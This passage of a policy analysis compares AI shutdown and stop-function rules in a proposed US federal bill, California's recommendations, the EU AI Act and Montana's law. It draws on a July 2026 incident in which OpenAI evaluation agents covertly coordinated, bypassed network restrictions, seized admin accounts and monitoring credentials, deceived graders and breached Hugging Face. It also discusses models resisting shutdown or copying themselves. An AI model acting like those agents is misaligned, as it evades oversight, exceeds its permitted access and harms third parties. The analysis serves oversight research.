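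Even then, the Secretary might have lacked the power to stop either model. On the narrow reading, the bill would not cover the more capable model, which OpenAI had not released, or GPT-5.6 Sol, which was too new to have earned any revenue in 2025.

### From the order to the court

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would have no right to a hearing beforehand. The order could require any of the four actions in the capability clause, or something milder, as long as it was "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The proportionality test concerns only the incident. The Secretary would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for individual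 orders, so the Secretary could issue one without considering its effect on, for example, a hospital that depends on the model.

After receiving an order, the company would also have to do three things as soon as practicable. First, it would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, which would keep evidence for investigators and allow a later restart. Second, it would have to tell users and operators, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. This would help a business switch to another system, but it could also warn an attacker using the model, because the bill has no exception for suspect accounts. Third, it would have to confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. CISA would then check this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and the Secretary would report to Congress on the incident, the determination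 and the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the check or the report.

A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary, the same official who issued the order, to reconsider. The petition would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that petitioned at the last moment might therefore not get an answer until a week after the order.

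The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The bill does not require the company to petition the Secretary first. It also sets no deadline for the court and does not mention temporarily suspending the order, though general federal procedure lets a company request that. The first week would matter most. If the order was mistaken, the company would lose revenue that it could not easily recover, and its customers would lose a service. But suspending every challenged order automatically would allow any real danger to continue. Because an agent can act quickly, keeping the order in force seems the better default, though it makes a prompt hearing more important.

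The bill also has no provision for ending an order. It does not set an expiry date or require the Secretary to lift an order once the company has fixed the problem. After the 48 hours, a company might return to the Secretary with evidence of a repair, but it would have no right to a decision.

### Penalties and daily revenue

The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability. Both fines would require notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but neither would require that harm had occurred. This makes the $2 million daily penalty much stronger than SB 1047's. After eight days without a shutdown capability, a company could owe $16 million, more than SB 1047's $15 million maximum for a first violation involving a model that cost $150 million in computing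 power.

The $20 million fine looks weaker as a deterrent when compared with the revenue a developer would lose in a full shutdown. A developer with revenue of $47 billion a year takes in about $129 million a day, so the maximum fine would be less than a sixth of the revenue it would lose in one day by complying.

| Annual revenue from the model | Revenue per day | Maximum fine for defying an order, as a share of daily revenue |
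|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | about 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $47 billion | $129 million | about 16% |

The fine would be severe for a company just above the coverage threshold and least effective against the largest developers. The comparison exaggerates the incentive to disobey, because stopping a model also saves some running costs, and a company that openly defied a safety order would risk lawsuits and the loss of customers. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal district court for an injunction. Ignoring an injunction would put the company in contempt of court, a stronger threat than the fine. But getting an injunction takes longer, and the emergency power is meant to allow action sooner than a court can act. A maximum fine set as a percentage of revenue would work better across companies of different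 sizes.

Another clause could weaken the penalties further. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not treat it as a violation. This is reasonable for a late form or a faulty notice, but the clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders, and the defect need not be minor. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown and the company's mechanism failed because of a software fault, the company could repair the fault within 30 days, argue that it had never broken the law, and so avoid fines of up to $580 million. Excluding emergency orders from the clause could solve this.

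### California's order and recommendations

Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September. The order gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to make their recommendations but did not itself impose a shutdown duty on companies, and Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session, as Jefferson Public Radio reported. On 23 September he appointed four outside experts to advise the agencies. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists an emergency shutoff and independent evaluators based inside the companies among the proposals under consideration.

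The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends a shutdown capability and a state power to order its use. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which reprints the governor's announcement, describes the capability as a set of verified "risk-containment protocols". *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that companies would prepare the protocols with their cloud providers, and that the protocols would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. The federal bill, by contrast, mentions neither training nor the cloud companies whose help a developer might need.

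CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would also have to demonstrate that they could shut models down in an emergency. According to Al Bayan, independent technical bodies would periodically test their shutdown procedures and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Neither SB 1047 nor the federal bill requires such a demonstration.

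The quality of that proof would depend on the testers. California has just enacted a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety (SB 813) and a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405), and Newsom's order directs agencies to put both into effect faster. The November report proposes that the state license the verifiers and be able to revoke a licence if they lose their independence or expertise. It also suggests that state officials might assign evaluations, so that developers would not choose their own testers. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to report that a shutdown took too long.

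The developer would have the first responsibility to contain an incident. The state could order a halt if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that would remove the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger passed. The order would take effect at once and remain in force during judicial review, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it temporarily. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

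Accounts of the report differ on when the state could intervene. CalMatters describes a power for cases in which companies refuse to contain a system, while Al Bayan also includes companies that are unable to. The difference matters for drafting a bill because a refusal is easy to prove only if the state has already asked the company to act and received an answer. An order to a company that cannot stop its model would also achieve little unless the state could order the cloud provider to act as well. Legislators would have to decide whether to give the state that power.

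| | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Stop inference, end or suspend access, shut down | Containment protocols that include halting training, disabling agents and restricting access |
| Proof before an emergency | None required | Demonstration, with periodic independent tests |
| Who orders | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | State officials |
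| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred, outside structured testing | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing human control |
| Limit on the order | Proportionate to the incident | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| End of the order | No provision | Officials rescind it when the imminent danger has passed |
| Challenge | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Judicial review; developer can seek a temporary injunction |
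| Effect during a challenge | Stays in force | Stays in force unless a court suspends it |

The two triggers would lead to different results in the cases above. With compelling evidence of an imminent threat, California could act before a released model had helped anyone build a biological weapon. It could also act on an agent that had escaped from a test, because its trigger, as UA.News describes it, does not depend on whether the model was being tested. But the federal government could act in some cases where California would have to wait. For example, a model that hid one harmless action from a monitor would meet the federal definition but probably fall well short of California's.

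A least-restrictive rule also works only if companies can stop a model selectively. If a company can stop its model only for all users, the least restrictive measure available is a full shutdown. Anthropic could not stop its model selectively in June because it had no way to check users' nationality. A state order limited to users in California would raise a similar but smaller problem, since a company can estimate a user's location but may not know where a business customer's own users are. California's protocols therefore need to specify partial measures that companies have tested in advance.

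The federal bill is still in committee, and its July announcement named no Senate partner. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and has since won a seat in Congress, has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation once he takes office, according to CalMatters.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers' plans for kill switches in general leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified. This criticism applies only partly to the federal bill, which names the official who decides and lists the events that permit an order. However, several of those events are vaguely defined, and the official has wide discretion within them.

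The Secretary of Homeland Security and the two officials the Secretary must consult are all political appointees. An administration could use a minor covered incident to pressure a company it was in a dispute with. It could also decline to stop a dangerous model made by a company it favoured, because the bill says that the Secretary "may" issue an order, and nobody else could compel one. The second risk deserves as much attention as the first. President Trump called September's appeals to slow AI development a "conspiracy", Jefferson Public Radio reports, although his Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models three months earlier.

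The sponsors answer that the government is already intervening and that a statute would make intervention more orderly. Representative Lieu wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and his office stresses that the response would match the severity of the incident. The sponsors' answer is a good argument against relying on export controls, since the bill provides for consultation, a report to Congress and a specific route to court. It is less convincing as a reply to fears of misuse, because the main safeguard, judicial review, comes after the shutdown. Other critics reject a mandatory kill switch altogether. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that it would make critical infrastructure less secure, and the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*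 (2026) claims that it would cause a catastrophe rather than prevent one.

Supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll, reported by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that voters want companies to be able to stop their models, but it does not show whom voters would trust to order a shutdown.

The federal bill sets no standard of proof for deciding that an incident has occurred. A court reviewing the Secretary's decision would normally apply a fairly lenient test, asking whether it was reasonable on the available evidence. California's "compelling evidence" standard would protect developers better, but officials may struggle to gather such evidence in a few hours when most of it is on the developer's servers. The federal government could subpoena the evidence, which takes time, or rely on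 what the company chose to tell it.

California's plan offers a more practical source of information. Under the recommendations, the independent verifiers would assess models continuously, have sufficient access to them and give regulators unredacted findings, UA.News reports. An official facing an emergency could then start from recent tests of the same model and its shutdown procedure. The verifiers could not observe everything that happened in an attack, but they could tell the state whether the developer's account was plausible and which partial measures were likely to work. The federal bill has no equivalent, but Congress could add one without changing the rest of the scheme.

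## Stop functions for systems in use: the EU AI Act and Montana's critical-infrastructure law

SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act concern the ability to stop a frontier model. The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) instead requires a stop function in each high-risk AI system. A system consists of a model and the software, data connections and equipment that put it to use, and one model can run inside thousands of systems. In 2025, Montana legislators considered a similar requirement for AI that controls critical infrastructure but removed it before passing the bill.

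An electricity distributor might buy grid-control software that a vendor built on a frontier model, which runs on the model developer's servers. If the software starts opening the wrong circuit breakers, an operator at the distributor can press a stop button. The software then stops acting on the model's outputs, and the distributor's staff take over. The model keeps running for its other customers, including other distributors that use the same software.

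That is the right result if the fault lies in the vendor's software or the distributor's data. If the fault lies in the model, every affected customer has to notice the problem and stop its own system, and some will be slow. Withdrawing the model would protect all of them at once, but it would also cut off systems that were working safely. The two duties deal with different failures, so one cannot replace the other.

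### What Article 14 requires

People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

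The Act does not define a safe state, and the right one depends on the system. A program that ranks job applications can just stop, although someone may then have to reconsider the candidates it has already rejected. Grid-control software that stopped could leave a town without power, so its safe state might be to hold the last safe settings or pass control to a conventional program. Article 14 requires a safe halt to be part of the product's design, whereas SB 1047 would only have required developers to take disruption into account when they shut a model down.

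Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping a system and does not require drills. Its oversight requirements, including the stop function, apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the vendor of a program that only gives advice could argue that users need no stop button because they can ignore the advice. That argument would be much weaker for software that acts on its own.

The provider, here the vendor, must decide before sale which oversight measures the system needs. It must build them in where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the distributor, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 specifies the number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm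 a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The vendor may need help from the model's developer, for example to cancel requests that the model is still processing. Under a July 2026 amendment, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. This could give a vendor some leverage over a much larger developer, but it does not oblige the developer to be able to stop the model for everyone.

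Article 14 also leaves out many dangerous uses of frontier models, because it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It would not have applied to the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, since testing a model's hacking skills is not a listed high-risk use. It would usually not cover a general coding agent either.

### When the stop function becomes compulsory

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to take effect for systems in the listed areas.

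| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in listed areas, such as hiring and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

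Many private companies will be able to use systems without a compliant stop function for longer than the table suggests. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy of its grid software in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years. Software changes often, but the vendor and the regulator may disagree about which updates are significant. Replacing the underlying model with a more capable one would probably count.

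The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The Act treats AI in infrastructure as high-risk only if it is a safety component. Software that serves only to improve efficiency or automate a task no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The grid-control software would remain covered, while a program that forecasts demand to save money might not.

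Article 14 no longer applies directly to industrial machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until it does, it is unclear how closely the stop function for an AI-driven machine will follow Article 14.

### What developers of the most capable models must do

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. It does not mention shutting a model down or having the ability to do so. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does mention withdrawing a model. Independent experts drafted the code to show how a company could meet the Article 55 duties.

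Companies that sign the chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only while its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or may soon become so, the company must hold back, restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". It must also add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment before proceeding. The chapter commits companies to act, whereas SB 1047's main clause required them to have a shutdown capability. A company that can't withdraw its model can't keep the commitment, but the chapter doesn't separately require it to build a shutdown mechanism, test one or meet a time limit.

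Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as SB 1047 would have let developers choose the conditions for a shutdown. The Code restricts that choice more tightly. For the main risks, the company must define and justify measurable capability levels, leave a safety margin and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. The commitment covers models a company uses itself as well as those it sells, so it could apply to a dangerous internal test.

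Two other parts of the chapter come closer to a shutdown duty. Signatories must assess loss of control, which the Code describes as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company with no dependable way to stop its model would struggle to justify calling that risk acceptable. The security measures also include a register of every device and location where the company stores an unreleased model's weights, though it may use another measure that serves the same purpose. A company needs to know where its copies are before it can stop them all.

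The Code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Omnibus confirms that following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A signatory that kept an unacceptably risky model on sale would break its commitment under the Code, but the Commission could fine it only after proving a breach of the Act itself.

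### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

The Commission has a separate power over models, whether or not the developer signed the Code. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". Under Article 101, a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $47 billion, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion. Daily fines at the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum rate would reach that amount in 70 days.

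The conditions for withdrawal are loose. The Commission must evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it requests safeguards against a systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawal does not repeat this condition. Read literally, the text could therefore let the Commission demand the most drastic measure on less evidence than a milder one. A developer would contest that reading, and a court might well agree that withdrawal cannot be "appropriate" without evidence of a comparable concern. Even on that reading, the text doesn't require a prior incident, so the Commission, unlike the Secretary of Homeland Security under the federal bill, could act on a newly discovered weakness in a model's safeguards.

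Article 93 suits a dispute about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, but it would be of little use in an emergency that unfolds in hours, such as an agent already breaking into other companies' computers. It sets no deadline for the company to comply and contains no emergency procedure. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers suitable safeguards, the Commission may make them binding and close the case. It can also demand documents first, under *Article 91*.

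The power is also limited to Europe. Making a model available on the market means supplying it commercially on the Union market, according to the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A developer could comply by cutting off European customers while it continued to train the model, use it internally and sell it elsewhere. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system prevents further supply, while recalling it takes back or disables what customers already have. For a model on the developer's servers, both would probably mean closing access.

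The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* page. It is uncertain whether the Commission has used this power, because the article does not require the Commission to publish its requests.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office power over systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chat application. If such a system breaks the Act, the Office can order its withdrawal or recall. That could remove the application from the European market while leaving other companies free to build products on the same model. This procedure can also be slow, because the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act when a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach. National authorities remain responsible for AI in critical infrastructure.

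### Montana's abandoned shutdown duty

The original Montana bill would have required more preparation for a shutdown than Article 14 does. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it in January 2025, applied to any organisation that let AI wholly or partly control critical infrastructure. The organisation had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". It also had to plan for running the facility without the AI, and review and test that plan every year.

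This duty was only to disconnect the AI, so a power company could have met it with a switch that blocked the AI's commands, even if the model continued to run on somebody else's servers. The annual test would have been the most useful part, because operators who rely on AI for years may lose the skill to run a plant without it, and a test would reveal this before an emergency.

The Montana Legislature's marked-up committee text shows that Zolnikov himself asked for the amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" with "a risk management policy". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening of the rules. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* still lists it under a title that includes "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which may explain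 why people credit Montana with a shutdown law.

As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the deploying organisation only to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as the federal government's voluntary AI risk framework. The duty, now in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), arises "after deploying the system" and has no deadline. The organisation does not have to include a shutdown procedure in the policy or test one. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough, and the Act sets no penalty for having no policy.

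Even this duty may not cover the systems that matter most, because it applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. Laws elsewhere use the phrase for decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. A utility could argue that adjusting a valve is not that kind of decision, though that reading would leave the section on infrastructure with very little to regulate.

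The rest of the Act makes it harder for public bodies in Montana to impose a stronger rule. Restrictions on the lawful private use of computing must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the final text lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could still accept shutdown as a compelling interest. The Legislature could restore the shutdown duty by statute, but a city or state agency imposing it would probably have to meet the compelling-interest test.

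## What it takes for a required shutdown to work

A law requiring a company to be able to shut down its model helps in an emergency only if the company can complete a series of steps in time. Someone has to detect the danger and decide to act. The company then has to revoke access, stop inference on every server, halt whatever the model's agents have started elsewhere, bring dependent services to a safe state and confirm that the shutdown is complete. The shutdown clauses in SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act mainly concern the middle steps, so a company could comply with either and still fail to stop its model in time.

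### The response to the July 2026 breach

The Hugging Face breach shows how long some of these steps can take. OpenAI published a detailed chronology in a technical report in August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but OpenAI's response was outside their remit. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

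| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders trace suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, rebuilds it and resumes evaluations |
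| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs of the evaluation and finds the link to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped |
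| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another version from the same family |

The alert that led to a response came eight days after the breach began. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later, and took ten days from the alert to shut down the last version it reports finding. These figures do not show how fast it could have stopped the model if it had tried to at once, because on 19 July it set out to stop only one evaluation and extended the shutdown to the whole model family later.

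By then the attack was over. Wijk and colleagues found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they do not know why the runs ended. OpenAI's chronology records no decision to stop them.

### Detecting the danger and deciding to act

The federal bill's capability clause does not require monitoring. In July, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the problem before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer concerned about its own data. It connected the two incidents only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service.

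One reason is that OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work, not on research workloads such as this evaluation. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made that estimate in hindsight, and the alerts it had already received did not lead it to stop the agents permanently.

On 27 June the responders understood roughly what was happening, but the evaluation continued. In early July OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found in the software service, but the agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*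 (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response.

A duty to have a shutdown capability would not have corrected these decisions. SB 1047 would have made developers write down the conditions for a shutdown, but a company could have limited those conditions to cases where outsiders had already been harmed. It could then have let the evaluation continue on 27 June without breaking its own rules.

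OpenAI has since changed its procedure. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding concerning activity, and it expects the teams that receive an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and still has to clarify who may decide to pause or terminate an activity. A law could require a similar pause by default, and require developers to name a person with the authority to stop a model at any hour.

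### Stopping every copy

Revoking customer access does not stop a developer's own tests, because they do not depend on customer accounts. OpenAI could have closed every customer account without affecting the July agents. To stop a customer's agent, the developer has to end jobs already in progress as well as refuse new requests. A company that can only refuse new requests could truthfully report that it had revoked access while an agent finished its task.

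To stop only the attacking agents in July, OpenAI would have had to identify about 700 among tens of thousands. Stopping the whole evaluation was simpler but still took time. OpenAI is now developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task, which suggests that it had no quick and dependable way to do this in July.

Stopping inference on every server also requires an accurate list of the model's copies, because a working shutdown mechanism may still miss a copy the company has forgotten. The version that OpenAI shut down on 29 July was a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, that was still in light use. It was discovered six days after staff had reported that all work with that model family had stopped.

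The same gap would undermine the final step, confirmation. If the Secretary of Homeland Security had ordered a shutdown of the model family and OpenAI had confirmed it on 23 July, OpenAI would have been honest but wrong. An audit limited to the servers on OpenAI's list would have repeated the error, so auditors would need to search independently, for example by checking which chips were still busy and why. The federal bill's 30-day allowance for correcting technical defects might have excused the mistake.

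### What continues after inference stops

Ending inference does not stop programs that an agent has already started or cancel passwords it has copied. The July agents had run their own software on Hugging Face's servers and taken credentials for several of its systems. Inside OpenAI, agents had created 22 administrator accounts and compromised systems. Responders removed the accounts and began rebuilding the systems.

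On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this. The company also has to cancel the credentials and remove the programs its agents leave behind, which none of the shutdown clauses mentions.

Usually only the owner of an outside machine can clean it up. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a company under an order to notify the model's users and operators, but not the owners of systems its agents had entered. A company could therefore stop inference, inform its customers and comply with the order while its agents' programs kept damaging a victim who didn't know about them. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face on 20 July, but by then Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials itself.

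The developer also needs to plan for services that depend on the model. It cannot bring a power company's control software to a safe state, because only the power company and its software vendor know what that state is. But the developer can tell customers in advance how the service will behave when it stops, warn them before a shutdown if there is time, and keep a substitute available. If it has done none of this, its managers may be afraid to use the shutdown mechanism even if it works.

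### Measures short of a full shutdown

The federal bill would have the Secretary consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", in which the response depends on how severe and immediate the risk is. The term echoes the title of *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams on how developers can respond to dangers they discover after releasing a model.

Throttling limits how fast a model runs, how many requests a user can make or how much computing power the model receives. In July the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several in under 13 hours. If throttling had slowed them tenfold, this would have taken more than five days. The extra time helps only if somebody has already noticed the attack, and OpenAI had not.

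The developer can also disable a single capability, such as internet access. On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access from the research environment where the evaluation had run. But a restriction like this fails if the model can get round the software that enforces it. OpenAI had restricted the agents' requests after the 5 July alert, and the agents got round those restrictions within days. If a model has already escaped one set of restrictions, ending inference is safer than adding another.

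Falling back to an earlier model keeps customers' services running if the earlier model does not share the fault. Both models took part in the July breach, although GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the agents. Replacing the main model with GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have left some of the danger in place. A fallback also needs servers ready to run it, and customers need to have tested their products with it.

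Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that these controls are costly and burdensome to add, and that existing systems do not necessarily have them. She also said that some business customers already ask AI suppliers for similar powers in their contracts. Developers could therefore recover some of the cost by selling customers the same selective controls they build for emergencies.

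### Cutting off hospitals, utilities and cyber defenders

The harm from a shutdown depends on what customers use the model for, how long the outage lasts and whether they have a substitute. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters can manage without it for a day. If the model decides which emergency scans doctors see first, the hospital needs staff who can take over immediately. Similarly, a utility can manage longer without a forecasting tool than without software that operates its equipment.

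Cyber defenders are a harder case, because they may need the model to deal with the incident that prompted the shutdown. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They say the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking interfered with their work, so the company had to exempt them. Disabling the model's hacking capability for everyone would also have obstructed them.

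An exemption for named defenders would help when the danger comes from malicious users, but it makes less sense when the model itself is under suspicion. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them in its analysis, because agents running the same model had taken part in the attack.

Shutting down an unreleased model is much less disruptive. Only a few OpenAI staff used the main model involved in the breach, so a pause on 27 June would have delayed some research without interrupting service to any customer. The case for stopping at the first serious alert is therefore strongest for internal models, which the federal bill covers least clearly. With a widely used model, it will often be better to suspend the suspect accounts first and shut the model down if the danger continues. California's November report likewise treats a full shutdown as a last resort, according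 to Al Bayan.

### Drills, time limits and outside testers

A realistic drill could reveal many of these failures before an emergency. It would begin with an unannounced alert, to test whether the staff on duty recognise the danger and know who can order a stop. The company would then stop a running model while a separate team looked for copies it had missed. The company could limit the disruption by using an internal model, or by first moving a small share of customers to a fallback, which would also show whether the fallback works.

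Any time limit for a shutdown has to specify when the clock starts and stops. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation, until the next day to block new runs, and ten days to shut down the last version it found. Another company with the same record could report any of these as its time to stop. The most useful definition would start at the first credible alert and end when an independent check finds no copy running. A law could set separate limits for making the decision and carrying it out, so that a fast shutdown mechanism could not make up for a slow decision. OpenAI's new 30-minute targets cover notification and the decision to pause, but not the time needed to finish stopping a model.

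California's recommendations would give outsiders a role in these tests. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the announcement of the November report, proposes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The testing could therefore cover an unreleased model like the one in the July breach. UA.News reports that licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures.

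A bill based on these recommendations would need to state how often shutdown tests take place, what counts as a pass and who chooses the date. If the company chooses the date, the test will measure how well its engineers carry out a planned shutdown. It will reveal little about monitoring or the decisions tired staff make at night, which is where OpenAI's problems in June and July began.

### If the model resists

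These duties assume that the model does not prevent its own shutdown or keep running outside the developer's servers. OpenAI was able to stop its models in July. It found that they had tried to deceive the evaluation's automated graders, but found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. A model that tried to keep running would be harder to stop.

Agents obtained credentials for part of OpenAI's security monitoring in the hours between the alert and the first stop on 19 July. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models may attack the systems that control them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve the problem.

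A shutdown order would not help much against a model that had disabled the shutdown mechanism. Under the federal bill, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction is grounds for an order, but the order would require the same company to try again to stop the model, perhaps by the same means. A second shutdown method that the model could not access, run by another organisation, would offer better protection. SB 1047's duty on cloud companies would have provided one for some models.

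In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues recommend more research on containment and want developers to build validated safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. California's proposed tests for resistance could supply some of that evidence. But a pass would show only that the model did not resist under the test conditions, and a later version would need testing again.

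## Logging duties: what must be recorded, by whom and for how long

METR's investigators could study about 1,300 transcripts of the agents behind the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had kept them, although no law on frontier AI required it to. The EU AI Act has the most detailed logging rules of the laws and bills on runtime control, and American drafters have asked for much less. But the Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, so they would not have covered the test that led to the breach.

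### What a high-risk system must be able to record

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The article defines the events by their purpose. A system must be able to record whatever is relevant for:

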